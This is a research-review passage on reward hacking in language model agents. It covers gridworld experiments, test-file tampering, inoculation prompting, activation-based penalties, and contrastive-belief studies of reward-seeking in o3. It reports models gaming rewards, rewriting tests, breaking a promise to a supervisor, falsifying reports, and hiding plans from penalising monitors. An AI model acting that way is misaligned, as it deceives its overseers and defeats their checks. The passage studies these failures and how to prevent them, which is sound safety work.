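In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grids into text and gave them to four large language models without explaining the goal. In the absent supervisor grid, all four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini, for example, had an average observed reward of 28.1 but a true reward of 13.4.

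Çağatan and Zhao count this as specification gaming, another name for reward gaming, but the scores point to something simpler. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) puts the long way at 41 points and the shortcut at 47, or 17 with the penalty. An agent that makes no other mistakes would therefore average:

| Policy | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
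| Always take the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Take the shortcut only when the supervisor is away | 44 | 29 |
| Always go the long way | 41 | 41 |

Always taking the shortcut is the worst of these policies, even by observed reward. The models seem to have taken the shortest path to the goal in a grid that nobody had explained to them, which isn't much evidence that they were pursuing reward.

The training results are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four did badly on both observed and true reward, with no gap of this kind between the two. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a true reward of about 25, although its training stopped before it had fully settled. An agent that always took the shortcut couldn't average an observed reward above 32, and one that always went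 the long way would have no gap between the two rewards. The largest model's scores fit a model that had begun to behave differently when the supervisor was away.

In the boat race, the two larger models learned to step back and forth on one tile, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the grid and earned an observed reward of 24.1. Honest racing therefore earned at least as much observed reward as the trick, but the trained models found the trick first, and training reinforced it.

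Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, encouraging the model to explore, letting it see more of its past and making its choices more random, but none of these changes to the training removed the problem. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a related model, to complete laps helped more, raising its true reward from −9.1 to 22.0. They stress that this is still far below the 48.4 that the Thinking version achieved without being told, but these are two different models. Not knowing the task was clearly a large part of the Instruct model's difficulty.

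A high true reward can also be misleading. In another grid, the agent can disable a tile that may switch it off, but the designers don't want it to. Qwen3-235B-Thinking left the tile active and scored well, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to pick up.

Tomato watering is the only one of the three grids that tests tampering. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.3 and a true reward of 3.4, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. Çağatan and Zhao didn't train any models in this grid, so their results don't show whether a language model would learn to use the bucket through reward training.

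### Remedies during training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study summarised by Rogero, found that models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so developers who checked only the conversations could have concluded that the problem was gone.

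A method called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the developers tell the model that reward hacking is allowed. If it then cheats, it is following instructions, so the training doesn't reinforce cheating against the developers' wishes. The method is meant to limit what else the model learns from exploiting the reward channel. It doesn't secure the channel or stop the model from exploiting it. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why the method works and have since found gaps in it, and that Anthropic's researchers recommend it only as one protection among several.

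Wu and Tang tried to stop the tampering itself with a penalty based on the model's internal activity. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, one describing a shortcut and the other an honest approach. The average difference in the network's activity between the two gave them a "shortcut" direction, and they scored each answer by how far the activity pointed that way. If an answer's standardised score $z$ was above average, they changed its reward $r$ to

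$$r' = r\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{1 + e^{-z}}\right)$$

Phi-4-mini's tampering rate was 84.0 percent with $\alpha = 1$ and 24.9 percent with $\alpha = 2$. With $\alpha = 1$, a tampering answer that scores just above average keeps almost half of its 3.5 points, or about 1.75, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that fails the tests. With $\alpha = 2$, the tampering answer's reward is negative, so it earns a lower reward than the failing program.

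Wu and Tang also tested a simpler penalty, for which another language model judged whether each answer exploited the evaluator:

| Training | Phi-4-mini: tampers | Phi-4-mini: solves | Llama: tampers | Llama: solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the tests, no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Access, penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Access, penalty from internal activity | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
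| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

After training, Wu and Tang gave every model access to the tests to measure tampering, then removed that access to measure how many problems the models could solve. The models that never had access during training tampered least and solved the most problems. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting permissions is generally simpler than their method, which they developed in a deliberately insecure setting.

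The penalties still worked much better than the detector in REALab, where the agent kept tampering as before. One likely reason is that the REALab penalty passed through the same register as the reward, whereas here the algorithm applied it after the tests had run, where the model couldn't reach it. Tampering here also earned at most 3.5 points, rather than hundreds of times the normal reward. But Wu and Tang trained for only 200 steps, which gave the models little time to find answers that avoid the penalty. They also say they took the internal score from the last token of the prompt, which is the same for all answers to one problem, so that score couldn't distinguish between them. They may have done something else, which anyone repeating the experiment would need to know.

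A model may learn to evade a monitor that penalises it, as with the REALab detector. METR cites OpenAI experiments in which this happened, and Rogero adds that a model penalised for its written reasoning may hide its plans and keep cheating. METR prefers to use the monitor to find weaknesses in the scorer and then fix them. This takes more work, but each fix removes the reward for a trick without rewarding the model for hiding it. Myopic training, as in MONA, could also help when tampering takes several steps, but a model can rewrite a test function in a single answer.

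### Reward, imitation or habit

A language model might alter its scorer for at least three reasons. It may pursue reward, meaning that it works out what will score well and does that. It may imitate the many accounts of cheating, by people and by machines, in the text it has read. Or training may have strengthened shortcuts that the model applies to similar tasks without considering reward, as Turner's objection would suggest.

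Imitation can't fully explain Anthropic's 2024 result, because the model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, although it had presumably read much the same text. Some of METR's observations look more like habit than the pursuit of reward. In one task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to programming problems when there were no answers to read. But a model that pursued reward and wrongly believed the answers were there would do the same.

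Watching a model's behaviour is not enough to settle this, because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its user act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
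2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

The size of the effect is the difference between two rates,

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where the first term is how often a model does $f$ if it believes that the grader $G$ rewards $f$ and the developer $D$ opposes it, and the second is how often it does $f$ if it believes the reverse. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership want, never how AI models behave, so a model couldn't produce the difference by copying behaviour from them. Giving the two parties opposite wishes was necessary too. In earlier trials, models had inferred that if one party wanted something, the others probably wanted it as well.

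Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and could then complete its work only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke it 87 percent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, had a similar result.

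They also tested coding style preferences where neither option is better, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions of o3 sided more strongly with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. Preferences changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. But the increase was weak or uncertain in two of the four main sets of tasks, and the researchers can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader.

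This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model pursue reward. It fits the expectation that training on many different tasks leads a model to represent the score. At least for these versions of o3, it also counts against the view that reward only strengthens habits. But they were not the released model, and the method can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

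Habit may still explain much of the cheating in other models. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. The training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Kimi may have learned to cheat without paying much attention to the grader's preferences, or the documents may have changed its beliefs less.

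A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it is thinking about its grader. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, cited by Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of such thinking in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is evidence that the representation helped it earn reward.

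The same method could test reward tampering more directly than by studying behaviors that aren't tampering, such as breaking a promise to finish a task or choosing a style of quotation mark. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that its reward comes from a test file in its working folder, and another copy that its reward comes from a protected version of the file, so editing the local one changes nothing. They would then give both copies a hard problem and permission to edit the local file. If the model pursues reward, the copy that believes its edits count should edit the file much more often, whereas a model with a habit of rewriting tests should do so in both cases. To measure imitation, the researchers could keep the belief about reward fixed and add documents in which other AI models rewrite their tests.
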